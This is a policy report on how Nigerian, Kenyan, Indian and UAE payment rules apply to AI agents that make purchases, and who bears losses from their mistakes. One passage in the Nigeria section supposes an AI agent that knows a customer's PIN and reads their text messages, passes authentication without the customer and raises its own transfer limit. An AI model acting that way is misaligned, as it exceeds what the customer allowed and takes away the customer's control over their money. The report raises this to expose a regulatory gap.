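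The central bank tried again in a February 2026 report on financial technology. *CBN to launch open banking roadmap in three months* (Agbo, 2026) reports that the bank promised an implementation roadmap within three months, while The Guardian Nigeria describes a commitment to a phased rollout during the year. The bank also proposed live market pilots to move products from testing to authorisation in areas such as AI and cross-border payments, according to the law firm Templars' *Client Alert CBN Fintech Report* (2026). A company with a payment agent could use such a pilot to show the central bank how the agent's limits work before any permanent rule exists.

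In mid-2026 BusinessDay still described the phased launch as upcoming. On 1 June the Central Bank of Nigeria launched a new strategy, *Payments System Vision 2028* (2026). Its aim of wider adoption of open banking and APIs by 2028, reported in BusinessDay's *Roadmap projects 15m new users, 40% cash ratio, faster digital transactions*, is a weaker commitment than a launch date.

Data storage rules may also be an obstacle for foreign AI companies. A separate circular requires licensed payment firms to store and manage data on Nigerian payments inside the country, according to Chambers and Partners' *CBN introduces new requirements for Nigeria's payments ecosystem*. A licensed firm that used an AI model hosted abroad would have to work out which payment records it could send to the model.

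### One phone, one app

The central bank moved faster on security than on open banking. Losses to payment fraud rose from 11.6 billion naira in 2020 to 52.3 billion in 2024, according to TechCabal's *The CBN has a big plan for payments by 2028* (2026). In some of these frauds, criminals take over a victim's phone number, receive the bank's codes and empty the account.

The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Additional Functionalities for Instant Payment* (2026), a circular of 12 March, responds to such takeovers. It took effect on 1 July and applies to practically every licensed firm in digital payments, as Afriwise's *Device Binding and Transaction Caps* notes. Its main requirements are:

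- A mobile banking app may be active on only one device at a time. Moving it to another device triggers a new activation and authentication.
- In the first 24 hours after activation, the bank must limit transactions to 20,000 naira (about $15) or less. On a new account this covers money coming in as well as money going out.
- The first time a customer logs in to internet banking on a new device, the bank must run an additional authentication check.
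- Banks must monitor incoming and outgoing payments for fraud and restrict suspicious ones.
- Customers may switch instant payments off and on again, at any time and for any period, and may adjust their own transaction limits.

The one-device rule is a serious barrier to an AI agent that operates a banking app. If the agent ran the app on a phone in a data centre, the customer's own phone would lose access. If the agent ran on the customer's phone, it would satisfy the rule, and the bank would see an ordinary payment from the right device. The rule therefore pushes unattended software towards the customer's phone, where the bank is least able to notice it.

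Internet banking is more open. The extra check applies to the first login on a new device, so an agent in a browser could keep its access after the customer helped it log in once. Whether it could then pay would depend on the bank's checks on each transfer.

The first-day limit is a "maximum transaction limit" of 20,000 naira, which might apply to each payment or to the whole day's total. If it applies to each payment, a program could send ten payments of 19,000 naira, 190,000 in total, without breaking the rule. Banks may set stricter limits to prevent this.

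### Opting out

Before the circular, banks did not have to let customers switch off instant payments in the mobile app, according to Mondaq. Instant payments are on by default for new customers. A customer who opts out cannot send online instant transfers to anyone else, at their own bank or another, until they opt back in, but they can still make a transfer by visiting the bank. Changing the setting requires multi-factor authentication.

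This right is useful against an AI agent that sends transfers. A customer who sees unfamiliar payments can stop the next one without finding out which program sent them. They could also keep instant payments off while on holiday. But the switch covers the whole account, so stopping the agent also blocks the customer's own instant payments.

The circular mentions only transfers, so direct debits and saved-card charges presumably continue. Like India's draft stop switch, this control doesn't cover the payment methods legitimate software is most likely to use.

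Adjustable limits might help more. A customer could open a separate account for an AI agent, put 40,000 naira in it and set a low transfer limit. The bank must assess the risk of any change to the limit, and the new limit applies as soon as the customer passes multi-factor authentication.

The circular puts "customer consent" in brackets after that authentication, as though the two were the same. But an AI agent that knew the PIN and could read the customer's text messages could pass the check without the customer and raise its own limit, up to 25 million naira if the bank's assessment allowed it. An agent's maker can prevent this by keeping the codes from the agent, but the circular doesn't require that.

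The Central Bank of Nigeria has separately drafted rules on fraud in which customers are tricked into sending money. The rules would apply to all electronic channels for push payments.

### Cash agents as regulated delegates

Nigeria already has detailed rules for cash agents, the delegates who handle other people's money from shops and kiosks. The central bank issued new Guidelines for them in October 2025.

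The central bank has not proposed applying the Guidelines to software. This report makes the comparison because the Guidelines cover several problems that AI agents also raise: how much a delegate may handle, whom it works for, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

A customer may withdraw up to 100,000 naira a day (about $73) through cash agents, and 500,000 a week. Each cash agent may pay out at most 1.2 million naira a day (about $875).

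Cash agents must run this business through a dedicated account with their principal, the bank or payment company they represent. From April 2026, the Guidelines allow each cash agent only one principal. Before then, a shopkeeper might have had terminals from three or four companies and used whichever was working. The principal is responsible for what its cash agents do when providing its services, so a customer with a complaint can go to a regulated company instead of the kiosk owner.

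The most interesting of these rules for software is the daily limit on the delegate. UPI Circle's limits and the UAE's consent caps apply to one customer at a time, so they would not stop a faulty update that affected thousands of customers. A cap on an AI agent's total daily spending across all its customers would stop the resulting payments once they reached the limit. The cap would have to be far higher than 1.2 million naira, and perhaps depend on how many customers the agent normally serves. The company or payment scheme operator enforcing it would also need to recognise the agent's payments, and Nigerian banks have no standard way of doing that.

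Exclusivity is a poorer fit for AI agents. Having only one principal makes a cash agent easier to supervise and makes clear which company is responsible. But an AI agent that could use only one bank would be less useful to a customer with accounts at three. Requiring one responsible company for each AI agent, while letting the agent work with several banks, would keep most of these benefits.

The comparison between cash agents and AI shopping agents is weakest on responsibility. A cash agent acts for the bank, which chooses, trains and pays the agent and earns money from the service, so it is fair for the bank to answer for the agent's conduct. The bank can also dismiss anyone who cheats customers. An AI shopping agent acts for the customer, and the bank may never have heard of it and has no power to correct it. If the bank were liable for every such agent, it would have a strong reason to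 block them all.

The same reasoning applies better to the company that supplies the AI agent. Like a cash agent's principal, that company decides what its agent can do, profits from the agent's work and can withdraw it. It also sees patterns across customers that no individual customer can see. However, the central bank already licenses the principals of cash agents and can fine them or revoke their licences, whereas a foreign AI company might not have a licence.

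A bank offering its own AI agent in its own app would be much closer to the existing model. The bank would have chosen the software and could limit, monitor and withdraw it, as it can with a kiosk in Ibadan. There would then be little reason to give the customer less protection than someone who hands cash to a shopkeeper.

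## What can software start on its own in Kenya?

Software in Kenya can request money from a customer at any time, but M-Pesa normally pays only after the customer types a PIN on their own phone. The main exception is the standing order, which needs a PIN only at the start. Safaricom designed both features, and Kenyan law largely lets it decide which outside firms may use them.

### A letter instead of a licence

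Safaricom approached the Central Bank of Kenya about M-Pesa in August 2006, when the country had no law on mobile money. AFI, a network of central banks and other financial regulators, published a timeline of what followed. The central bank asked for more information, Safaricom sent a detailed plan for reducing the risks, and the consultancy Consult Hyperion assessed the system. Lawyers advised in January 2007 that M-Pesa was not banking business. In February the central bank issued a letter of no objection, a statement that a regulator sees no legal bar to a proposed activity. M-Pesa launched in March and had 175,000 customers by June.

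Some central bank officials had wanted nothing to do with it. Njuguna Ndung'u, a former governor, recalled that they had suspected it was a money-laundering tool or a pyramid scheme, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). He said he had pushed for talks with the innovators instead.

For the next seven years, the central bank set mobile money providers' duties in the letters it sent them, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. The National Payment System Act received assent in December 2011 but took effect only in March 2014, and the Treasury issued detailed Regulations that August. By then Kenya had more than 26 million registered mobile money accounts.

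A letter with conditions would also be a quick way to admit AI agents. The drawback is that one company's system can dominate the market before general rules arrive, as happened with M-Pesa, and the rules then have to accommodate it.

### What the Act and the Regulations require

Kenya's *National Payment System Act* (2011) defines a payment service provider very broadly. The definition covers anyone who sends, receives, stores or processes payments electronically or provides "other services in relation to payment services", as well as companies that process or store data for providers or their users. Operating without authorisation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to 500,000 shillings (about $3,900), up to three years in prison, or both.

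An AI company that took a customer's instruction and passed it to M-Pesa would seem to fit the definition. Read literally, the definition would also seem to cover the company that hosts its servers, a problem the UAE's 2025 law also has. The Act separately limits who may regularly accept payment instructions on other people's behalf, mainly to banks, authorised providers and a few public institutions.

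The detailed duties are in Kenya Gazette's *The National Payment System Regulations, 2014* (2014). Several would affect a provider that let software start payments:

- The provider must publish its charges and terms, and give customers and the central bank seven days' notice of material changes.
- After each debit, it must promptly give the payer a reference number, the payee's details, the amount and the date.
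- It must keep its service secure and reliable, with an audit trail of every transfer from start to finish, and store the records for at least seven years.
- It must tell the central bank 30 days before any substantial change to the service, such as access through a new electronic channel.
- It must also give 30 days' notice before outsourcing an operational function. If the function is important, the contract must let the central bank supervise the contractor.

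The Regulations do not require the provider to warn a customer before a debit, as Indian banks must do for recurring payments.

The Regulations require little outside access to providers' systems. A provider's systems must be "capable of becoming interoperable" with others, and the provider "may" make arrangements to connect them, so it can comply without connecting to anyone. The Regulations define an electronic transfer as an instruction from a payer to a provider. They create no role for a licensed third party that sends the instruction, such as the UAE's service initiation firm.

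The definition of an agent covers processing payments "through any electronic system" on a provider's behalf, as well as handling cash. Safaricom could therefore in principle appoint an AI company as its agent. But Safaricom would be liable for what the company did within the scope of their agreement, including its software's mistakes, and it has little reason to accept that liability for a company that works for the customer.

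Kenya does not allow a cash agent's contract with a provider to be exclusive, the opposite of Nigeria's rule. Kenya's rule would suit an AI agent that pays from accounts at several providers.

### Safaricom's own rules

Safaricom's customer contract settles much of what the law leaves open. The *M-PESA Customer Terms & Conditions* forbid customers to give their PIN to any third party, including Safaricom's staff. Safaricom treats every correct PIN entry as the account owner's, and the customer is responsible for all instructions on the account. Completed payments are final, although Safaricom may reverse one for fraud or obvious error if the recipient has not yet spent the money.

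The Regulations make a provider liable for payments made without the customer's knowledge. But a provider can exclude that liability by contract if it proves the customer was at fault, or if the payment appears at first glance to be the customer's own. A customer who gave an AI agent their PIN would therefore have a weak claim if the agent bought the wrong thing.

Businesses sign separate terms, which include instructions, guides and manuals that Safaricom may issue "from time to time", according to its *M PESA Access Channels Terms and Conditions*. Safaricom can therefore change what a business's software may do by issuing a new manual.

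### From the shop's server to the customer's phone

Software reaches M-Pesa through Daraja, Safaricom's set of APIs. A quarter of M-Pesa transactions now go through APIs, according to Safaricom's Esther Waititu in *Safaricom unveils Daraja 3.0 as M-PESA API transactions surge* (Kanali, 2025). A business needs a live M-Pesa collection number to connect, and it confirms the connection with a one-time code sent to an administrator's phone.

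Suppose a customer in Nairobi orders groceries for 1,450 shillings (about $11) from a supermarket's website. *M-Pesa Express Simulate*, Safaricom's guide for developers, describes the payment steps.

1. The supermarket's software obtains an access token, which lasts an hour.
2. It sends Daraja a request with the supermarket's number, the amount, the customer's phone number, a short reference and a web address for the result.
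3. Daraja checks the request and acknowledges it. No money has moved.
4. A prompt appears on the customer's phone. The customer doesn't have to type the supermarket's number or the amount, because the software has already supplied both.
5. The customer enters their M-Pesa PIN or cancels.
6. M-Pesa checks the PIN, debits the customer and credits the supermarket.
7. M-Pesa sends the result to the supermarket's software and a confirmation by text message to the customer.

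Safaricom promotes the prompt as a way to reduce mistaken payments, since customers no longer mistype numbers. The transaction is a pull payment in which the supermarket requests the money and the customer approves the transfer at the last moment by entering a PIN.

### What the PIN stops

An AI agent could do everything in this purchase except step 5. It could compare supermarkets, fill the basket and give the customer's phone number at checkout. The supermarket's own system would then send the prompt. The agent's maker would not need a contract with Safaricom, and the payment would look like any other sale in M-Pesa. An AI agent can therefore already shop at any Kenyan website that uses the prompt, as long as the customer is there to approve the payment.

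The agent cannot buy while the customer is asleep, out of coverage or on another call. Splitting an order, which can help a program linked through UPI Circle, does not help here because each payment needs its own prompt and PIN. If a dishonest shop deceived the agent, the customer would still have to approve the bill.

The PIN requirement is much less effective at preventing payment for the wrong goods. The reference in the prompt can be at most 12 characters long, enough for an order number but not for a list of groceries. The customer sees whom they are paying and how much, so they have to check the basket elsewhere. A customer who receives several prompts a day from an agent they trust may soon approve them without reading them.

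Safaricom rejects a second prompt to the same customer for the same amount if it arrives within two minutes, and businesses should wait at least a minute between requests. These limits should prevent most accidental double charges, but software could still send a series of prompts for slightly different amounts.

Daraja's prompt is also a tool for the business that receives the money. An AI company that wanted a customer to enter their PIN once for purchases at three shops would have to collect the total itself and then pay each shop. That would make it a payment intermediary, which needs the central bank's authorisation and Safaricom's consent.

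### Standing orders

M-Pesa Ratiba lets customers schedule recurring payments that need no PIN after setup. Safaricom (2024) announced it as a way to pay rent, school fees, insurance and family upkeep. To set it up, a customer opts in with a PIN, chooses a payee, an amount, a frequency, and first and last dates, then enters the PIN again. The payee can be a business or another M-Pesa customer.

A tenant who finishes setting up a rent payment at 8.15 p.m. will pay at 8.20 p.m. on each due date, because the system runs the transfer five minutes after the time of setup. After setup, the tenant only needs a sufficient balance.

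Ratiba allows much larger automatic payments than India's AutoPay, with fewer warnings. The Ratiba details below come from Safaricom's FAQ page, *M-PESA Ratiba*.

| | UPI AutoPay, India | M-Pesa Ratiba, Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Largest debit without a new PIN | 15,000 rupees (about $160), or 100,000 for insurance and a few other purposes | 250,000 shillings (about $1,940) |
| Amount | Fixed, or variable up to a maximum | Fixed |
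| Warning before a debit | At least 24 hours | None for orders set up through the phone's dial menu |
| Number of permissions | No limit in the E-mandate Framework | No limit |
| Cost to the customer | Free | 5 shillings a payment, plus the usual charges |

The 250,000-shilling ceiling is M-Pesa's ordinary limit for one transaction, and its ordinary daily limit of 500,000 shillings (about $3,900) also applies. Safaricom, unlike the Reserve Bank of India, set no lower ceiling for payments that nobody approves at the time.

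Safaricom's documents conflict on some important details. According to the answers to customers, a payment fails if the balance is too low, and customers cannot edit an order. Under the *Terms and Conditions for Use of the M-PESA Ratiba Service* (2024), customers can edit orders and may cover a shortfall with Fuliza, M-Pesa's overdraft. The terms also provide for a notice before each payment, with no exception for the dial menu. These discrepancies are tolerable for a known monthly rent payment, but they would matter more if software were creating the orders, because a customer should know in advance whether an automatic payment can put them in debt.

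A business can also propose a standing order from its own website or app. Safaricom's *M-Pesa Ratiba* describes how the business's software sends the details and the customer gets a prompt, where entering a PIN once both enrols them in Ratiba and creates the order. Orders can range from one-off to yearly. Unlike the ordinary prompt, this is a commercial API, so the business must first negotiate and sign a contract with Safaricom.

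Ratiba is a poor match for an AI agent that decides what to buy, because the customer fixes the payee, the amount and the date. If a grocer agreed, the customer could work around this by sending the grocer 500 shillings a day for 30 days and letting the agent order against that credit, up to 15,000 shillings (about $116) in all. The arrangement resembles India's Reserve Pay, except that the money leaves the customer's account before the goods arrive. If the grocer closed, the customer would have to seek a refund instead of waiting for a reservation to expire.

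Other payments may eventually need fewer approvals. Daraja's latest version, launched in November 2025, added APIs for payments by connected devices, according to Khusoko, a business news site. If Safaricom let those devices pay within a preset allowance, that would be the nearest Kenyan equivalent of UPI Circle. Safaricom also directs customers to its virtual card, M-PESA GlobalPay, for some payments that Ratiba doesn't handle. An agent paying with that card would be partly under Visa's rules, as card-based agents are in the UAE.

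### How much depends on M-Pesa

The central bank has become openly worried about relying on a single system. On 20 January 2026 Governor Kamau Thugge told two parliamentary committees that an M-Pesa failure would "significantly impair the real economy". The lawmakers were examining the government's plan to sell a 15 per cent stake in Safaricom to Vodacom, a South African telecoms group. TechCabal's *If M-Pesa fails, Kenya’s financial system could wobble, central bank says* gives the figures:

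- M-Pesa processed transactions worth 83.7 trillion shillings (about $650 billion) in 2025, around four times Kenya's annual output.
- Trust accounts at commercial banks held about 250 billion shillings (about $1.9 billion) of customers' money.
- Safaricom handled 95 per cent of retail payment transactions and had more than 32 million active users a month.

The comparison with national output exaggerates Kenya's dependence on M-Pesa, because output includes goods and services once, while payment totals include the same money each time it moves, from employer to worker to landlord. M-Pesa's share of retail payments and its connections to every major bank, the tax authority and the electricity company are better evidence of dependence. Thugge said that no alternative matched M-Pesa's reach, acceptance and liquidity.

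M-Pesa's market share fell from 98 per cent to 89 per cent by December 2025, according to the Communications Authority, the telecoms regulator. That figure probably measures accounts, while the central bank's 95 per cent measures transactions. Many Kenyans may have opened an account with the rival Airtel Money without moving much of their spending there. Techeconomy's *Safaricom’s Grip on Kenya’s Mobile Money Market Weakens as Airtel Gains Ground* (2025) attributes the shift partly to the 2022 rules that let customers send money between providers. But Ratiba cannot yet send standing payments to Airtel or Telkom customers.

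Because payments in Kenya are concentrated at Safaricom, a developer who connects an AI agent to its Daraja API can reach almost every Kenyan shopper, whereas one in Nigeria would have to deal with many banks. But a fault or a change of terms at Safaricom could stop the agent from working almost everywhere in the country.

### The planned national system

The central bank wants a system for instant payments among banks, mobile wallets and other financial firms. In June 2025 Techeconomy reported that the central bank was modelling it on UPI, in partnership with India's NPCI, and that it might be live by 2026.

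In December 2026, Gituku Kirika, who runs the company behind Pesalink, an instant transfer network among banks, said Kenya had made significant progress on shared infrastructure but still needed to open up its payment systems, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). His company wants customers to reach different institutions without a separate technical connection for each. Pesalink relies on M-Pesa for most transfers between individuals, according to TechCabal, so the company would gain from more open systems.

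A new network would not necessarily change which payments software can start. If it only carried transfers that customers begin in their own provider's app, an AI company would be no better off. Kenya would have to copy both UPI's technology and its rules for outside apps, and apply those rules to M-Pesa accounts. Safaricom would then lose some control over the screen where its customers pay.

The government also proposes to replace the present Act. The Treasury and the central bank published a draft National Payment System Bill for comment until 9 October 2026 (Polity, *Kenya National Payment System Bill, 2026 proposes comprehensive overhaul*, 2026). The bill would let the central bank require banks and payment providers to share customers' data with licensed third parties (Abuya, *Kenya’s new payments bill could force banks to share customer data*, 2026). M-Pesa is among the services affected,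 according to Techweez's *New Payment Bill Wants to Force Banks and M-PESA to Open Up* (2026).

As with Nigeria's open banking framework, access to data would not by itself let an AI agent pay. The customer would still have to answer the prompt.

### Who decides on access?

Services built on Daraja depend on Safaricom's permission. In 2022 PrivPay, a Kenyan start-up, launched one that let people pay through M-Pesa without revealing their names and phone numbers to shops, which often use such details for marketing. It claimed 30,000 users. In May 2023 Safaricom suspended PrivPay's collection account and wrote, "Your business model is not permitted by Safaricom." TechCabal's *PrivPay shutdown after Safaricom cut API access over compliance violations* (2024) reports that the company closed.

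PrivPay said Safaricom had agreed to the model before launch and changed its mind after press coverage. Safaricom said the service broke anti-money-laundering law, and asked PrivPay for a payment provider's authorisation or a letter of no objection from the central bank. Authorisation can take up to six months, and PrivPay had not pursued it because of the time and resources required.

Safaricom acted much like a regulator when it judged the business model, interpreted the law and imposed a penalty that ended the business. A company shut out of M-Pesa has few other ways to reach Kenyan shoppers. The central bank must give an authorised provider at least 14 days' written notice, and consider its reply, before revoking its authorisation, but the Act places no such duty on Safaricom when it disconnects a business.

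Safaricom has a good defence, however. A service that hides who is paying makes it harder to trace criminal money, and Safaricom must answer to the central bank for what passes through M-Pesa. The Act's definition is so wide that PrivPay probably needed authorisation regardless of Safaricom's view. Safaricom also left the final decision to the central bank, since it would have accepted a letter from the regulator.

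Those who think the central bank remains in charge can point to its control over M-Pesa itself. The bank sets the transaction limits, which have risen from 70,000 shillings in the 2014 Regulations to 250,000. The operator must notify the bank of new functions 30 days in advance. If the bank formally designates a payment system as important to the public or to financial stability, the operator needs its approval for substantial changes, and amendments to the system's rules have no effect without that approval.

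For example, the central bank recently approved hiding part of each phone number in M-Pesa confirmations, according to Magoba (2026), in *Why your next M-PESA transaction may look different*. Safaricom could not decide on its own how much of a payer's identity a shop sees.

The same example also supports the critics. Nearly three years after PrivPay closed, Safaricom gave Kenyans some of the privacy that PrivPay had offered. The central bank's approval determined whether a Safaricom feature could go ahead, but it did nothing for a competitor whose feature Safaricom had refused. Product approval lets a regulator block what the dominant company proposes, but it doesn't make that company open its system to anyone else.

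The central bank may already have the power to regulate how Safaricom gives outside developers access. The Act lets it add conditions to a provider's authorisation at any time, and those could include fair terms for developers, reasons for refusals and a right of appeal. Safaricom's control over access is therefore partly the central bank's choice. The draft Bill's specific power over data sharing would be harder for Safaricom to challenge than a new condition on its authorisation, but that power wouldn't cover starting payments.

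If an AI company wanted to offer Kenyans a weekly grocery allowance that its agent could spend at any shop without a PIN, Safaricom would first have to build or agree to the feature, then notify the central bank or seek its approval. If Safaricom refused, the AI company would have nothing to submit for approval. If Safaricom built an AI agent into its own app, it could give that agent the allowance while competitors' agents still had to use the phone prompt. The central bank would see Safaricom's plan at least 30 days before launch, which would be a good time to ask whether other companies' agents could have the same access.

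## Who bears the loss when an AI agent spends wrongly?

Refund rules for payments mostly cover cases where someone takes money from an account without the owner's permission, or where a criminal deceives or threatens the owner. An AI agent can also lose a customer's money by making a payment it had permission to make, but for something the customer never wanted.

Suppose a household tells an AI agent to spend at most about $40 on the week's groceries. On Monday the agent misreads a message about feeding a neighbour's cat and spends $15 on cat food from a genuine shop. On Tuesday it spends $20 on cooking oil from a fake shop, and nothing arrives. The total is $35, so the agent has kept to the limit.

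### India

A household in India could link an AI agent to its account through UPI Circle, which lets approved software pay merchants without a PIN. If the agent bought cat food for 1,400 rupees and oil for 1,900, the bank would make both payments because they are within the limits set by the National Payments Corporation of India. Under Reserve Pay, the agent could pay a fake shop only if the household had already reserved money for that shop.

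Whether the law would treat these payments as authorised depends on new Directions that the Reserve Bank of India issued on 24 June 2026. The Directions apply to payments made on or after 1 January 2027 and come in seven parallel sets for different types of bank (Reserve Bank of India, *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on ‘Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability’*, 2026).

The Directions treat a payment as fraudulent if a third party used credentials obtained from the customer by fraud, if the customer approved the payment under coercion, or if the customer did not authorise it. Unauthorised payments include those caused by the bank's negligence or by a "third-party breach". Such a breach is a fault that lies with neither the bank nor the customer but elsewhere in the system, for example with a payment app or a phone company.

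The cat food purchase fits none of these cases. Nobody committed fraud, and the household had given the agent permission to pay. The household would have to ask the shop to take the food back.

The fake shop is harder to classify because the seller stole no credentials and threatened nobody. A March draft by the Reserve Bank of India (2026) expressly covered a customer "tricked into willingly sending money" to a scammer posing as a legitimate recipient, but the final text leaves that out. *ELP IBC Update* (2026), from the law firm Economic Laws Practice, still describes the Directions as protecting customers whom fraudsters manipulate into approving payments. That is right for someone who approves a payment under threat, but doubtful for someone who willingly pays a fake shop.

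The draft also defined authorised payments to include those approved, under a standing instruction or mandate, by a third party that the customer had registered with the bank. A linked AI agent might well have met that description. The final text has no such definition, so the household could argue that the payment was a third-party breach because the AI company's software failed to recognise a fake shop. The bank would reply that the payment system worked correctly and that the household chose the agent.

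The answer matters because the customer's share of the loss depends on its cause:

| Cause of the fraudulent payment | What the customer bears | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's negligence, such as missing security checks or alerts | Nothing | None. The customer doesn't even have to report it. |
| A third-party breach | Nothing | The customer reports it within five calendar days. After that, the bank's own policy decides. |
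| The customer's negligence, such as sharing a PIN or installing a malicious app | The loss up to the time of reporting, less any compensation for small frauds | The bank may choose to waive the customer's share. |
| Any unauthorised payment after the customer has reported a fraud | Nothing | The bank bears it. |

The bank must prove that the customer is liable. Courts had already held banks to this under the older rules. Economic Laws Practice describes a 2026 case in which the Bombay High Court ordered HDFC Bank to reimburse about 3.8 million rupees (about $40,000) to a customer whose phone number criminals had taken over. The bank could not refuse the refund just by proving that it had generated a one-time code. By the same reasoning, a matching program ID should not be enough to prove that the household was careless.

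But the burden of proof applies only to complaints about fraudulent payments, and the bank itself classifies each complaint. If it decides the household authorised the payment to the fake shop, it doesn't have to prove negligence.

If the bank accepts that there was a third-party breach, it must return the full 1,900 rupees, backdated to the day of the payment so that the household loses no interest. It has 45 days to examine a domestic complaint and reply, or 60 if the payment crossed a border. For credit cards, it must provisionally credit the disputed sum within five days.

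If the bank finds that a payment was fraudulent but blames the customer's negligence, a new compensation scheme applies. It pays 85 per cent of the net loss or 25,000 rupees (about $265), whichever is less, on losses of up to 50,000 rupees. Reserve Bank governor Sanjay Malhotra said it would cover even customers who share a one-time code with a fraudster, according to PTI's *RBI announces Rs 25k compensation to bank customers hit by digital fraud* (2026).

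For the oil, the household would get 1,615 rupees and lose 285. The Reserve Bank would contribute 1,235, and the household's bank and the bank that received the money would pay 190 each. The household must report the fraud within five calendar days, both to its bank and to the national cybercrime helpline or website. Once the bank accepts the complaint and receives an application form, it has five days to pay.

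A person can claim only once in their lifetime, and the scheme covers only frauds that occur in 2027. Someone cheated of 1,900 rupees in February might reasonably save the claim in case they lose more later, but by December there would be little reason to wait. A loss of 50,000 rupees can bring 25,000 in compensation, but a loss of 51,000 brings none.

The bank must text the customer about every payment above 500 rupees and include a number the customer can reply to with an objection. The message includes the payee and the amount but not the goods, so a household might not discover a mistaken order of cat food until it arrives.

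The older rules in the Reserve Bank of India's *Customer Protection* apply to payments made before 2027. Under those rules, a customer also has zero liability for a third-party breach if they tell the bank within three working days of receiving its notice of the payment.

A customer who is unhappy with the bank's answer, or has had none after 30 days, can go to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman under a revised scheme that took effect on 1 July 2026 (Reserve Bank of India, 2026). The ombudsman can award up to 3 million rupees (about $32,000) for consequential loss and 300,000 rupees for time, expenses and harassment, according to the Reserve Bank's *Statement on the Feedback on draft Reserve Bank Ombudsman Scheme* (2026). The scheme covers only firms that the Reserve Bank regulates, so a complaint against an unregulated AI company or the cat food shop would go to a consumer commission.

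The household might also have a claim against a bank that failed to make proper checks, for example when it opened the fake shop's account. The New Indian Express' *Banks must compensate digital fraud victims for loss if due-diligence failure established* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 India's Supreme Court said banks must compensate fraud victims where a failure of due diligence is established. Hardly anyone, though, would go to court over 1,900 rupees to prove such a failure.

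### The UAE

Suppose that, in the UAE, the AI company works with a licensed payment firm, and the household permits payments to any shop, capped at 150 dirhams a week (about $41). The cat food costs 55 dirhams and the oil 75, so both payments fit within the cap and go through without fresh approval.

The payment firm can still be liable even though the household gave valid consent. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (21) Liability for Unauthorised Transactions, Defective Transactions and Data Breaches*, part of the Open Finance Regulation, makes the firm liable for late or defective transactions, including when it fails to ensure that a transaction was properly authorised. In a dispute, the firm must prove that it processed the transaction correctly. The bank is liable for other failures in carrying out the transaction.

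The phrase "correctly processed" could help the firm, which might show that the amount, the payee and the permission all matched. Open Finance UAE's *Limitation of Liability Model* (2025), part of the central bank's standards, is more specific. It assigns each type of failure to a party, which must cover the direct loss and usually pay a fixed sum as well. The table below shows the rows most relevant to an AI agent. The last two come from an earlier version, published in May 2025.

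| Failure | Who pays | Fixed sum on top of the loss (dirhams) |
|---|---|---|
| The payment request does not match what the customer intended or knew | The licensed third party | 350 |
| The customer agreed to a long-lasting permission but does not recognise a payment made under it | The licensed third party | 500 |
| The customer cancels a permission in the third party's app, but payments continue | The licensed third party | 350 |
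| The bank misses a sharp rise in the number or value of payments | The bank | 250 |
| The third party takes on a shop without checking that it is legitimate | The licensed third party | 500 |
| The shop fails to deliver usable goods as described | The shop | 100 |

Of the four countries' rules, the row on customers' intentions comes closest to covering the cat food. If it applied, the payment firm would owe the household 55 dirhams plus 350. But the row's example is a checkout page that hides delivery charges, so the central bank may have meant only that customers must know what they are paying. In that case the row would not cover the cat food, because the price was clear and the agent chose the wrong product.

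The household has a stronger claim over the oil. The row on unrecognised payments gives the example of a customer who was not physically present and had not physically authorised the third party to start the payment. This describes almost every payment an AI agent makes unattended, so the household could claim its 75 dirhams plus 500. The row on unvetted shops is less certain to apply, because a firm that lets an agent pay any shop in the country may never have taken on the fake one as a client.

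If both claims succeeded, the household would receive 980 dirhams (about $267) for mistakes costing 130 dirhams. Awards of this size would give payment firms a strong reason to make agents check with customers before doubtful purchases. They would also give some customers a reason to complain about groceries they no longer wanted. If a firm handled 100,000 agent purchases a week and 1 per cent led to a 350-dirham award, it would owe 350,000 dirhams a week, over a third of the minimum capital for a licence.

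The November 2025 version makes each participant responsible for its tasks, including automated ones, and bars third parties from using customer contracts to dilute their duties. A licensed firm in the UAE therefore cannot avoid the liability table through its terms, including one like Wells Fargo's, which holds customers responsible for their AI agents.

Refunds are due as soon as the dispute is decided and the parties are told, but the model does not specify a number of days. The model does not cover indirect losses, such as the cost of a takeaway meal because there was no oil in the house. If the Hub failed, for example by letting through a payment without valid consent, its operator would be liable for direct losses of up to 5 million dirhams (about $1.4 million) per claim.

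The household should complain first to the payment firm or the bank. It can then go to Sanadak, the ombudsman the central bank set up for banking and insurance disputes. If the agent had paid by card, the card network's dispute rules would apply instead of the open finance table.

### Nigeria

A Nigerian household could use an AI agent inside an online marketplace that has saved the household's card. The agent can order from the marketplace's sellers without the household entering a new code. It could buy cat food for 20,000 naira and oil for 27,500, within a weekly budget of 55,000 (about $40). The budget is recorded only in the marketplace's software.

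The household agreed to let the marketplace charge the card, so its bank is likely to treat both payments as authorised. The central bank did not write its rules on cards and transfers for purchases that software chooses. The household's bank sees an ordinary charge from a shop the household uses, regardless of any instruction typed into a chat.

The household's best remedy is a card dispute. Its bank asks the marketplace's bank for evidence that the charge was valid, and the marketplace has to produce the order and proof of delivery. The marketplace can't prove that it delivered the oil, so the household should get its 27,500 naira back, leaving the marketplace to pursue the seller. But the marketplace can show that it delivered the cat food as ordered. Nigeria's 2018 consumer protection law allows buyers to return goods that don't match their description, but the tins contain what the label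 says.

Fast refunds are mainly for technical failures. A 2020 central bank rule gives banks 72 hours to refund an online payment that leaves the customer's account without completing the purchase. Both of the agent's payments succeeded, so the household would have to use the ordinary complaints process, which generally gives a bank two weeks to resolve the matter.

The household would be worse off if the agent had sent the money by instant transfer from a banking app. The receiving bank can freeze whatever is left in the fake shop's account, but getting the money back may need the recipient's agreement or a court order, and even MTN's payment service bank had to sue to get money back.

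The central bank's draft rules on customers who are tricked into sending money could improve this. They cover push payments, so a transfer might qualify, but a charge to a saved card would not, because it is a pull payment. Whether the customer was tricked is also debatable, since the fake shop deceived the software and the household may never have seen the website. If the final rules require the customer personally to have been deceived, they would exclude an agent's transfer unless they treat the agent's mistake as the customer's.

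If a complaint about the bank is not resolved within two weeks, the household can take it to the central bank's consumer protection department. Complaints about the marketplace or its sellers go to the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission.

### Kenya

In Kenya, the household would have to approve both purchases with its M-Pesa PIN. The prompt for the cat food shows the shop's name and 1,900 shillings, and the prompt for the oil shows the fake shop's business name and 2,600 shillings. Somebody in the household, expecting a grocery order, types the PIN both times.

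Those PINs make the household's legal position weaker than it would be in India or the UAE. Under the 2014 Regulations, the provider is liable only if the customer did not know about a payment, and this customer approved both.

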